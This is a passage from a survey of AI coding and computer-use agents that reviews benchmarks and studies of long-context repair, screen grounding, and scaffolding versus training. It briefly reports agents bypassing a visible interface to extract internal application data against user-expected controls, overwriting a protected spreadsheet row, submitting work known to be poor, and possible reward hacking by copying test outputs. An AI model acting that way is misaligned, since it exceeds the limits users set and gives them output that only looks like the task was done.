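Gemini 1.5 Pro's window of 2 million tokens could hold the complete project for only 21.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Removing tests, comments, documentation and files in languages other than Python raised this to 85.0%. For larger projects, the model first ranked the files by relevance, judging from their names, and the scaffold included as many as would fit. The scaffold then prompted the model to copy out the relevant code, reason through the problem and write the change, all in one reply.

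The scaffold sampled eight patches for each issue and chose among them in the same way as Agentless. This approach replaces the agent's exploration but still uses execution feedback to choose a patch. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved.

| Model | Agentless | CodeAct | Long context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.0% | 18.8% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8% | 46.4% | 50.8% |
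| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.2% | 58.0% | 48.6% |

In the last row, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the project and picked six files, and Claude wrote the patches from those files alone.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a GPT-4-era model, solved twice as many issues by reading the project as it did as an agent using CodeAct. That comparison favours long context, because CodeAct made only one attempt per issue and its developers had not adapted it to Gemini. Agentless is a fairer baseline because it chose from eight patches, as the long-context method did, and Jiang and colleagues had adapted it to Gemini after the original version scored only 11.0%. Long context beat the adapted version by six points, a statistically significant difference. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did over nine points better as an agent than with files chosen in advance, so long context was not a good substitute for the agent loop with every model.

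Reading everything also cost more, averaging $2.60 per issue, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. Caching could lower this to about $0.73 when a user asks repeatedly about the same code, but the benchmark's issues use different versions of each project, which makes reuse harder.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. In a trial on 100 issues without test-based selection, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and left out code comments. It solved 9% without the request for reasoning and 27% with the comments included. With prompts of 1 million tokens, it solved 32% when the files to change came first and 26% when they came last. That difference is only six issues, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence that position matters.

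Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, got much worse results from a similar idea. They gave GPT-5-nano 64,000 tokens of code that always included the files to change, and it solved none of 100 issues in a single pass. Another small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved 7% in a single pass. As an agent, GPT-5-nano solved 31 of 100. Its agent runs averaged fewer than 30,000 tokens, and the successful ones tended to be shorter, though that may be because harder issues take more steps.

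Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. Raju and colleagues used smaller models and asked for patches in a format that requires exact line numbers, which the models often got wrong. Jiang and colleagues had the model quote the old code next to its replacement, so a correct repair could not fail because of a miscounted line. An agent that miscounts a line sees the error when it runs the edit and can try again.

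## Images and screens as input

An agent that reads only text can edit code and run tests, but it can't operate a program that has no text commands, read a chart in a bug report, or see that a button it added covers the page title. The 2023 proposal included image input for these reasons. The scaffold puts a screenshot in the prompt, and the model can reply with a mouse or keyboard action instead of a shell command.

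### One step on a screen

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop, with programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. In the screenshot-only version, the scaffold captures the 1,920 × 1,080-pixel screen and sends it to the model with the task and a short record of recent steps. The model outputs a line of Python such as `click(300, 540)`, which clicks 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top. The scaffold runs that line and captures a new screenshot. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or has taken 15 steps. Coding agents use the same action loop, but here the observations are pictures.

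A small error in the coordinates can make the model miss its target. If it aims for the centre of a button 24 pixels high but lands 16 pixels too low, it clicks whatever is below the button. Halving the screenshot's width and height saves tokens, but an 8-pixel error in the image then becomes a 16-pixel error on the real screen.

The scaffold can spare the model from estimating coordinates. Operating systems keep an accessibility tree, a text description of the items on the screen, for software such as screen readers. The tree includes each item's name, position and size, so the model can copy the coordinates from it. Another method, set-of-marks, draws a numbered box around each item in the screenshot. The model answers with a number, and the scaffold clicks the matching item.

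### Knowing what to do and finding it on the page

An agent can fail because it chooses the wrong action or because it can't locate the right button. The ability to locate the right button is called grounding. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) measured action choice and grounding separately with SeeAct, a web agent that uses GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

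In one task, the agent had to rent a truck at the lowest rate. GPT-4V looked at a screenshot of the rental site and wrote that the next action was to click the "Find Your Truck" button. SeeAct then had to turn this sentence into a page element, an operation, and, if needed, a value such as a date to type. Finding the element was the hard part, because the pages in the test sets averaged about 500 to 600 elements.

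SeeAct tried three ways to find the element GPT-4V meant. In the first, GPT-4V described the element's text and type, and a program searched the page's HTML for a match. In the second, GPT-4V picked from numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot. In the third, a small model shortlisted 50 elements, and GPT-4V chose among text descriptions of them. For comparison, a person identified the intended element, which the paper calls oracle grounding.

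| Method | Correct steps on stored pages | Tasks completed on live sites |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, text only | 27.0–32.3% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4V, search by description | 12.1–19.0% | – |
| GPT-4V, numbered boxes | 13.9–23.7% | – |
| GPT-4V, choice from text descriptions | 32.7–42.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4V, a person finds the element | 61.9–65.0% | 51.1% |

The ranges cover three test sets of 30 tasks each. Numbered boxes worked badly even though the model only had to read a label. Of 100 cases where GPT-4V described the right action but picked the wrong element, it made up a box or label in 54 and failed to connect the box with its label in the other 46.

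Poor grounding lowered scores by at least 20 percentage points on stored pages. The effect was smaller on live sites, where the agent completed 34 of 90 tasks with automatic grounding and 46 with a person's help. Better grounding might have prevented about 12 of the 56 failures, but GPT-4V failed the other 44 tasks even when a person found the elements for it. The stored-page test is stricter because it accepts only one recorded route, while on a live site the agent can take another route or recover from a wrong click. Zheng and colleagues still consider grounding a major challenge, and the gap between automatic and human grounding widened on longer tasks.

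SeeAct's large gain over text-only GPT-4 doesn't come from the image alone, because SeeAct also had the model describe its action before choosing an element, which the text-only agent did not do. One clear advantage of images is that they use fewer tokens. The HTML of the truck-rental page took up 186,490 tokens, more than GPT-4 Turbo's context window, while the screenshot took up 1,445.

### GPT-4-era agents and people

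*VisualWebArena* (2024) contains 910 tasks on self-hosted shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. The tasks require the agent to look at pictures, for example to buy the cheapest red blanket in a category. The table compares the results with those from OSWorld, whose tasks are more varied and often don't depend on pictures.

| Input | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, accessibility tree | 7.25% | 12.24% |
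| GPT-4, tree and picture captions | 12.75% | – |
| GPT-4V, screenshot only | – | 5.26% |
| GPT-4V, screenshot and tree | 15.05% | 12.17% |
| GPT-4V, numbered boxes | 16.37% | 11.77% |
| People | 88.70% | 72.36% |

In VisualWebArena, adding image captions from a small separate model to the text input raised GPT-4's score by 5.5 points. Switching to GPT-4V with a screenshot added another 2.3 points, and both GPT-4V agents also received the captions. Most of the gain on these visual tasks therefore came from turning images into text.

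On OSWorld, GPT-4V did no better with a screenshot and the accessibility tree than GPT-4 did with the tree alone. With only the screenshot, GPT-4V solved fewer than half as many tasks. Xie and colleagues still regard screenshots alone as the best long-term design, because some programs provide a poor accessibility tree or none. The computer science students they tested, who hadn't used the software before, took a median of less than two minutes per task.

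These results are now history. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the same benchmark.

### Revising a page by looking at it

A coding agent can also use images to check its own work. It writes a web page, opens it in a browser, compares a screenshot with the intended design and edits the code. This resembles a repair round, except that the model has to find the fault in the screenshot, because a page with a misplaced menu usually runs without an error message.

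*Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested one round of revision using screenshots on 484 real web pages. The model first wrote code from a screenshot of the target page and a list of the text on it. It then received the target screenshot, a screenshot of its own page, and its code, and was asked to make its page look more like the target.

One of the measures, block-match, checks whether the copy contains the right blocks of text. The score is the area of the matched blocks in both pages divided by the area of all the blocks in both. If a copy reproduces 80% of the target's text area exactly and adds nothing, the score is (80 + 80)/(100 + 80), or 89%. The table also includes results from a harder set of 80 pages.

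| Model | Pages | Screenshot only | With text list | After revision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4V | Standard | 85.8 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 93.0 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Standard | 90.2 | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 56.6 | 67.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hard | 61.7 | 75.1 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Hard | 72.3 | 73.7 | 71.2 |

The gains on the standard pages were small. On the hard pages, revision raised GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 3.2. Of the six models tested on those pages, revision improved this score only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The text list helped all six, usually much more than revision did.

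Revision could repair large faults on individual pages, in one case restoring missing text and raising block-match from 0.48 to 1.00. But Si and colleagues did not compare it with a second independent attempt, or with a revision that left out the screenshot of the model's page. Part of GPT-4o's gain may therefore have come from rewriting long code, regardless of the images it was given. A lower similarity score also doesn't always mean a worse page. When people compared 100 of GPT-4V's revised pages with the originals, they judged 49% close enough to replace the original and preferred the model's design in 64% of cases.

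Later systems build the cycle into a longer process. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes Frontend Diffusion, which turns a sketch into a requirements document and then into code, using Claude 3.5 to assess and revise the rendered page. The survey concludes that automated feedback significantly improves such code, but the mixed results on Design2Code's hard pages suggest that this depends on the model. *DesignBench* (2025) tests a wider range of work, including editing and repairing existing pages in React, Vue and Angular, three common web interface frameworks.

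### Bugs that appear on the screen

Fixing an existing program is harder than copying a page because the agent also has to connect what it sees to the right code. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) contains 619 issues from 17 JavaScript projects for maps, diagrams, web interfaces and similar visual software. Every issue includes an image or video in its description or tests. Some tests render a page and compare it pixel by pixel with the expected image.

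The best systems solved only 12.2% of the 517 issues in the main test set. On a smaller development set, removing the images lowered SWE-agent's score from 11.0% to 8.0% with GPT-4o and from 16.0% to 13.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each drop is about three issues. The loss was larger on issues where human reviewers had judged the image necessary, with Claude solving 17.6% of them with images and 8.8% without.

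Letting the agent see the running program helped less consistently. The team gave one version of SWE-agent a browser and a screenshot command so that it could reproduce a fault and check its repair. With GPT-4o, this version solved 12.2% of the main set, compared with 12.0% for the original SWE-agent. Claude did slightly worse with the tools, solving 11.4% compared with 12.2% without them. On the development set, about 20% of the agents' actions went to building web pages and taking screenshots of them, and almost three times as many runs hit the spending limit.

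The same test reversed an earlier result about planning. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence, had easily beaten SWE-agent on Python issues with GPT-4o. Here it solved 3.1%, although Yang and colleagues had spent 15 hours writing a JavaScript parser for it. Its search for the fault relied on code being organised as in Python, and in one case it missed the faulty component because the project defined it in a different style. GPT-4o identified that component correctly when shown the raw code.

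Someone had already reported the bug in each of these issues, but *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) gives the agent no bug report. The benchmark contains 200 open-source web applications, each with one real bug that appears only after a series of user actions. The agent gets the code, the running application, a browser, and a request that names only an area of the product, such as "board sharing and membership".

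The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 in the Cursor coding tool, passed 59.0% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 56.5%. Five agents also tried the tasks with a detailed description of the bug, which raised their pass rates from 35.0–51.5% to about 96%, so these bugs were easy to repair once the agents knew what was wrong.

The team used a model to read the records of the agents' runs and find where they went wrong. Agents reached the right feature in 75.4% of runs but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50.0%. In one application, a project board shared with a colleague never appeared in the colleague's sidebar. Reproducing this bug takes nine steps and two user accounts. All four agents whose runs the team inspected reached the empty sidebar, but only two treated it as a bug. Of the other two, Claude Opus 5 classified the behaviour as intended because the existing tests didn't require the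 sidebar to change, and GPT-6 Astra went on to look for other faults.

Operating the browser no longer seems to be the main obstacle. The benchmark grades repairs by having GPT-5.6 Luna follow written steps in the browser and report whether the bug is still there. On versions where the team already knew the answer, its reports were correct at least 99% of the time. But the same model passed 42.0% of the tasks when it had to decide what to test. SeeAct had almost the opposite problem, since GPT-4V often chose a button to click but couldn't locate it on the page.

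Agents also rarely looked at the screen unless told to. Without an instruction to test in a browser, Luna opened one in 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM-5.3 in 6. Adding the instruction raised Luna's pass rate from 39.5% to 42.0% and GLM-5.3's from 31.5% to 43.5%. Agents that browsed more did not necessarily pass more tasks. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 517 browser actions per task and passed 28.0%.

### Longer work on a desktop

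OSWorld 2.0, which the XLANG Lab released in June 2026, contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the rules, matching receipts with bank records, recovering an employee's details from an old report, and reacting to an email that arrives midway.

The benchmark gives two scores. If task i earns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

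$$\text{partial}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i,\qquad \text{full completion}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i=1]$$

The second sum counts only tasks with a perfect score. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, so an agent that misses one can earn most of the partial credit and still count as failing.

| Model at launch | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
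| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |

Dividing cost by completion gives about $350 per finished task for Opus 4.8 and about $200 for GPT-5.5. The tested models spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

Some failures come from the delay between taking a screenshot and acting on it. On a travel site, the model correctly located the close button of a moving pop-up advertisement in the screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the scaffold clicked. A person can easily follow the button and close the pop-up. Better grounding would not fix this, because the agent is acting on an outdated screenshot.

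In September 2026, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. The closest launch figure is the partial score of 54.8%, since the 20.6% figure measures full completion. Comparing the two partial scores is fair only if the tasks and scaffold were the same.

Newer figures do include full completion. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) cites an Anthropic system card that gives Claude Opus 5.5 a full completion rate of 48.7% and a partial score of 81.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1 42.8% and 80.7%. The report separates these figures from its main OSWorld 2.0 results because the task files and the scaffold had changed. Full completion has probably risen a lot since June, but some of the increase may come from those changes. Other results cover only part of the benchmark. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, uses an 82-task subset from the August release.

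*CLASHarness* (2026), a test of conflicts between several agents using computers, also shows a gap between partial and complete work. GPT-6 Astra scored 66.8% on average but passed only 28.7% of the tasks.

### Where text still works better

Text has an advantage when a program stores its data in files or accepts commands. To correct a date in 500 rows of a spreadsheet, an agent can run one short script and read the values back exactly. Through the screen, it would have to scroll, click and read small characters from pixels. In the original OSWorld, GPT-4o with a screenshot and accessibility tree solved 41.7% of operating-system tasks, many of which suit a command line, but only 6.2% of office tasks. People solved 75.0% and 71.8%, respectively. The operating-system figures come from only about two dozen tasks, but the difference is still large.

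OSWorld 2.0 tested newer models. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 split its work about equally between those methods and the screen. GPT-5.5 matched Opus 4.7's partial score with about a quarter of the output tokens, but it finished fewer tasks. The models also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the interface.

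Agents can make mistakes when they work through files. In one purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one of the approvals. Another task required a particular animated transition in a presentation, and GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered frames instead of using the program's own feature. The output resembled the requested transition but wasn't the editable presentation the user had asked for.

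Text access can also let an agent get around controls the user expects it to follow. *OSWorld 2.0* found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, for example by extracting an application's internal data through the browser. Some newer scaffolds openly offer both text and screen access. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent mouse and keyboard control and a shell on the same machine, so it can process files with commands and use the screen for programs that need it.

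## What the surrounding program adds and what training adds

A scaffold can give a model commands, test results, notes and screenshots, but the model's training determines how well it uses them. When an agent improves, either could be the cause. Some experiments change one and hold the other fixed.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measured the effects of the surrounding program and of training on the same tasks. It started with a simple agent that worked in a loop with a Linux shell and Python, and ran it on GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's post-training, the stage after initial training on text prediction that teaches a model to follow instructions.

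METR then kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's tool-calling format and added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and images. In the final version, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at each step, and a second copy of the model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| Simple agent, GPT-4 before post-training | 5 ± 2% |
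| Simple agent, GPT-4 of June 2023 | 30 ± 6% |
| Agent with all of METR's improvements, same model | 38 ± 6% |

Before rounding, post-training added 26 percentage points, about as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The ranges are 95% intervals, and if the last two scores are treated as independent, those scores are compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points. The same rough calculation puts the gain from post-training at 20 points or more. METR's tools and selection may well have helped, but probably less than OpenAI's training did.

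The 195 tasks came from 12 families, which included building a small web service, repairing a faulty server and answering hard questions with a browser. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the score, and coding and computer systems only 36%. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens. The agents' success had levelled off by that point, so a higher limit would probably not have changed the ranking.

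METR gives several reasons to distrust the exact numbers. It kept some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had some success on them, which can exaggerate differences between agents of similar ability. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained GPT-4, which still had to write commands in a set format. Better prompts might have narrowed the gap. Better fine-tuning might have widened it, since METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left many known techniques untried.

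In 2023, people argued over whether AutoGPT's failures came from GPT-4 or from the program around it. AutoGPT and a popular version of ReAct both did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent on the same model, so at least some of AutoGPT's failures must have come from the program. But METR's result also suggests that further engineering helps less once a simple loop works properly.

### Compute-equivalent gain

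Davidson, Denain and colleagues had tried to put such gains on a common scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more computation a developer would have to spend on the initial training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score only with the help of some technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach that score, then

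$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means the technique improves the score on that benchmark as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The gain may be much smaller on other tasks. For example, a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, while more training usually helps with most tasks.

The team took scores from published papers and ran no experiments of its own. Most of the techniques it examined had a gain above 5.

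| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost | Cost of each use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| LATS, a tree-search agent | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80× |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained verifier | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200× |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions | About 0.31% | 1× |

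The table gives training cost as a share of the cost of the initial training. InstructGPT brought no gain on many other language tests, so the last row does not mean that instruction training is generally worth thousands of times more compute. The cost columns are more informative. The developer pays for training once, and it does not change the cost of each answer, whereas a scaffold needs no training but the user pays for it every time.

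Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, and the one for LATS shows why. It combines a report that GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 on HumanEval with an outside guess that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. In later tests by Kapoor and colleagues, LATS closed only about half of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. If scores rise steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, that gain is equivalent to about three times the training compute. LATS did not improve GPT-4 Turbo's score.

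### Teaching a model to revise

Post-training can also target how a model revises its answers. GPT-4-era models often made their answers worse when they reviewed them without outside evidence. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried to train two of Google's Gemini models to avoid this.

Training a model to correct itself by imitating examples in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one worked poorly. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After the model was trained on its own successful corrections, its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 41.2%. Adding examples in which a right answer stays right stopped the fall, but revision then improved accuracy by only 0.4 points, because the model had learned to change almost nothing.

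Another version trained the model on wrong answers paired with correct ones. The model became better at correcting a fixed set of mistakes from an earlier model, but not at correcting its own, because its mistakes changed as it learned and no longer matched the examples.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on answers it has just written. It attempts a problem, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. But this alone did not teach revision either. Models tended to learn to write the best first answer they could and then repeat it, because this can earn full marks just as improving the second answer can.

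The method that Kumar and colleagues developed, called SCoRe, works in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalises the model for letting its first answers drift from those of the original model. The only way to earn more is therefore to revise better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns

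$$r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

where α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α set to 2, for example, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 and keeping a right one earns 1. Leaving a wrong answer wrong earns 0, and spoiling a right one costs 2.

Under this scheme, a model that fails first and then corrects itself earns 3 over both attempts, while one that is right twice earns 2. The model evidently did not learn to fail on purpose for the higher reward, because first answers on the maths problems were 60.0% correct both with the bonus and without it.

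The table gives results before and after training, in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures and give the two rates that determine whether a review helps.

| Model and test | First answer | Second answer | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 52.6 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 9.7 |
| The same after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 97.7 | 14.5 |
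| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval | 53.7 | 56.7 | 90.9 | 17.1 |
| The same after SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 94.3 | 31.9 |

On MATH, the model mainly learned not to change correct answers. On HumanEval, it almost doubled the rate at which it corrected wrong programs, although it saw no test results and had trained on a different set of programming problems. It fixed 25 of the 164 programs and introduced errors into 5 that had been correct.

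In one of the maths examples, the model corrected its mistake on a second look by calculating more carefully, without needing any new facts. The problem was to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n itself leaves a remainder of 2. The model correctly reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8, or 192, but then wrote that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. In its second answer, it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and gave the correct remainder of 3.

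Training on single answers did not have this effect. It raised the accuracy of first answers on MATH to 61.8%, but accuracy dropped to 59.4% on the second answer. A model can therefore become better at a task without becoming better at revising its answers.

SCoRe's revisions also improved accuracy more than independent sampling did at roughly equal compute. With 32 answers per problem and a majority vote, sampling all 32 independently raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and revising each once raised it by 10.5. SCoRe was trained for only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

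### Teaching a model to use test results

A coding agent can usually run the program it writes. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained models to learn from the results. Their scaffold gives the model a programming-competition problem and runs its answer on a few public tests. If any test fails, the scaffold returns the results and the model tries again, up to three attempts in total. A larger set of private tests then checks the final program.

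The reward is 1 if the final program passes every test and −1 if it fails any. Each answer without valid code subtracts 0.2. For example, a model receives 0.8 if its first program fails, its second reply contains no valid code and its third program passes every test. As in SCoRe, a further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Without private tests, the model would see every expected output and could earn the reward by copying those outputs into its program.

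The fair comparison is between three attempts with test results and three independent attempts, with one program submitted in either case. These are the percentages solved on the 165 test problems of CodeContests:

| Model | Three independent attempts | Up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| The same after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
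| The same after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |

Before training, feedback helped the models about as much as starting again, which fits the earlier comparisons of repair and repeated sampling. After training, feedback helped the larger model almost 10 points more than starting again did. The smaller model became worse at independent attempts but much better at repair. So repair loops had weak results in 2023 and 2024 partly because nobody had trained the models of the time to repair programs in this way.

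To test whether the models used the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with output from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer programs, but the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. With meaningless feedback, the trained models still tried different programs and sometimes found a correct one, though less reliably. The untrained models had often resubmitted the same program, even when the error message pointed to the mistake.

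Simpler methods did not raise the 70B model's score. Showing it examples of successful repairs lowered the score from 27.5% to 20.3%, and training it to imitate such examples left the score at 27.2%. When the model could write 100 programs and submit ten, RLEF raised the score only from 50.3% to 54.5%, so the training mostly helped the model reach a correct program in fewer attempts.

RLEF's benefits partly carried over to easier problems. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the 70B model became better at programming but not at using errors. Its score rose 5.4 points both with feedback and with independent attempts, so the advantage of feedback stayed at 1.8 points.

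### From o1-ioi to o3

OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to build its reasoning models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a hand-built selection procedure with further training. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school programmers.

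The contest splits each of its six problems into subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. The scaffold also had the model write programs that generate random inputs and others that check whether an input is valid. The scaffold ran every candidate on 256 of these inputs and grouped candidates that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and test results, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

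This earned 213 points out of 600. Fifty programs picked at random would have earned 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score would have been 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, so the model had written good enough programs for a gold medal but the scaffold could not pick them out.

OpenAI later tried o3 on the same problems. For each problem, it sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 that had taken the model the most computation to generate, which earned 396 points under the normal limit. The model had also learned to check its own work, a step OpenAI's engineers had not built into the scaffold. When correctness was hard to judge, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs, and compared the results.

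Ratings on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests, separate the contributions more finely:

| System | Rating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | 808 |
| o1-preview | 1258 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Selection raised o1-ioi by 407 points. About 70% of that gain came from the simplest check, discarding programs that failed the public tests, and the more elaborate steps added the rest. Moving to o3 added another 510 points.

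OpenAI concludes that the strategies o3 learned were "a more than adequate replacement" for the hand-built ones. The scores support this conclusion for the two complete systems. They don't show what selection would add to o3, because OpenAI did not report results for o3 with the o1-ioi procedure or with a random choice of programs. o3 also had outside help, since it could run code and something still had to choose 50 programs from 1,024.

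A later result suggests that selection was still useful. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) used a procedure much like o1-ioi's. It grouped many programs by their behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from them in turn. With gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download, it reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 contest, which no open model had done before.

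### Checking inside a reasoning trace

Before they answer, reasoning models write traces full of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which look like effective self-critique. To find out how often these checks change anything, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, took 3,427 traces on maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and located every point where the model reached a possible answer.

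When models checked their work after giving a first answer, more than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% of the checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

If a model's first answer is usually right, most checks should confirm it, so the 90% figure is less damning than it sounds. The gain in accuracy is the better measure, and it is small but positive for all eight models. GPT-4-era models often lost accuracy when they reviewed their maths.

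Kang and colleagues then trained two small models on traces cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, with the same number of tokens in each data set. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better checking. The team suggests that the extra text shows the model several routes to the same solution. Traces full of checks can therefore be good training data even if the checks rarely correct anything. *FoE (2026)* also argues that the first solution is the best one, and *Self-Verification Dilemma (2026)* that reasoning models check too much.

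However, this method counts only what happens after a model gives a complete answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,260 traces into single steps and labelled how each step related to earlier ones. It found that reasoning models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and final answers about 6 times. When a model corrected an intermediate step, the new step was more likely to be right than the old one, and much more likely to contribute to a correct final answer.

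The two studies are therefore compatible. By the time a reasoning model states an answer, it has already fixed many of the slips it can notice, so rereading the whole solution finds little. Lee and colleagues used other models for the labelling, and those models agreed only moderately with human annotators on how steps were connected, so the exact counts may be off. Neither study covers an agent that can run its code partway through and get evidence that rereading cannot provide.

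### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

An elaborate scaffold might add less if newer models plan and check their work on their own. METR tested this in February 2026 with two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which each company had tuned to its own models. METR measured the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

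METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop. It tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals before one is carried out. To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about as often as chance would predict. Codex outperformed Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

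Codex is a simple loop with longer instructions and a better file editor, and Triframe is more complicated than Codex, so this result does not show that simple scaffolds beat complicated ones. In preliminary measurements, the better scaffold depended on the model. GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct.

Claude Code and Codex are also designed for users who check in on the work, while METR's tasks allow no human input. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more "if you want", though no user could reply. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. METR's adaptations of both tools were also somewhat rough. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result, so the token budget was probably not the problem.

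### Scaffolds on eight benchmarks

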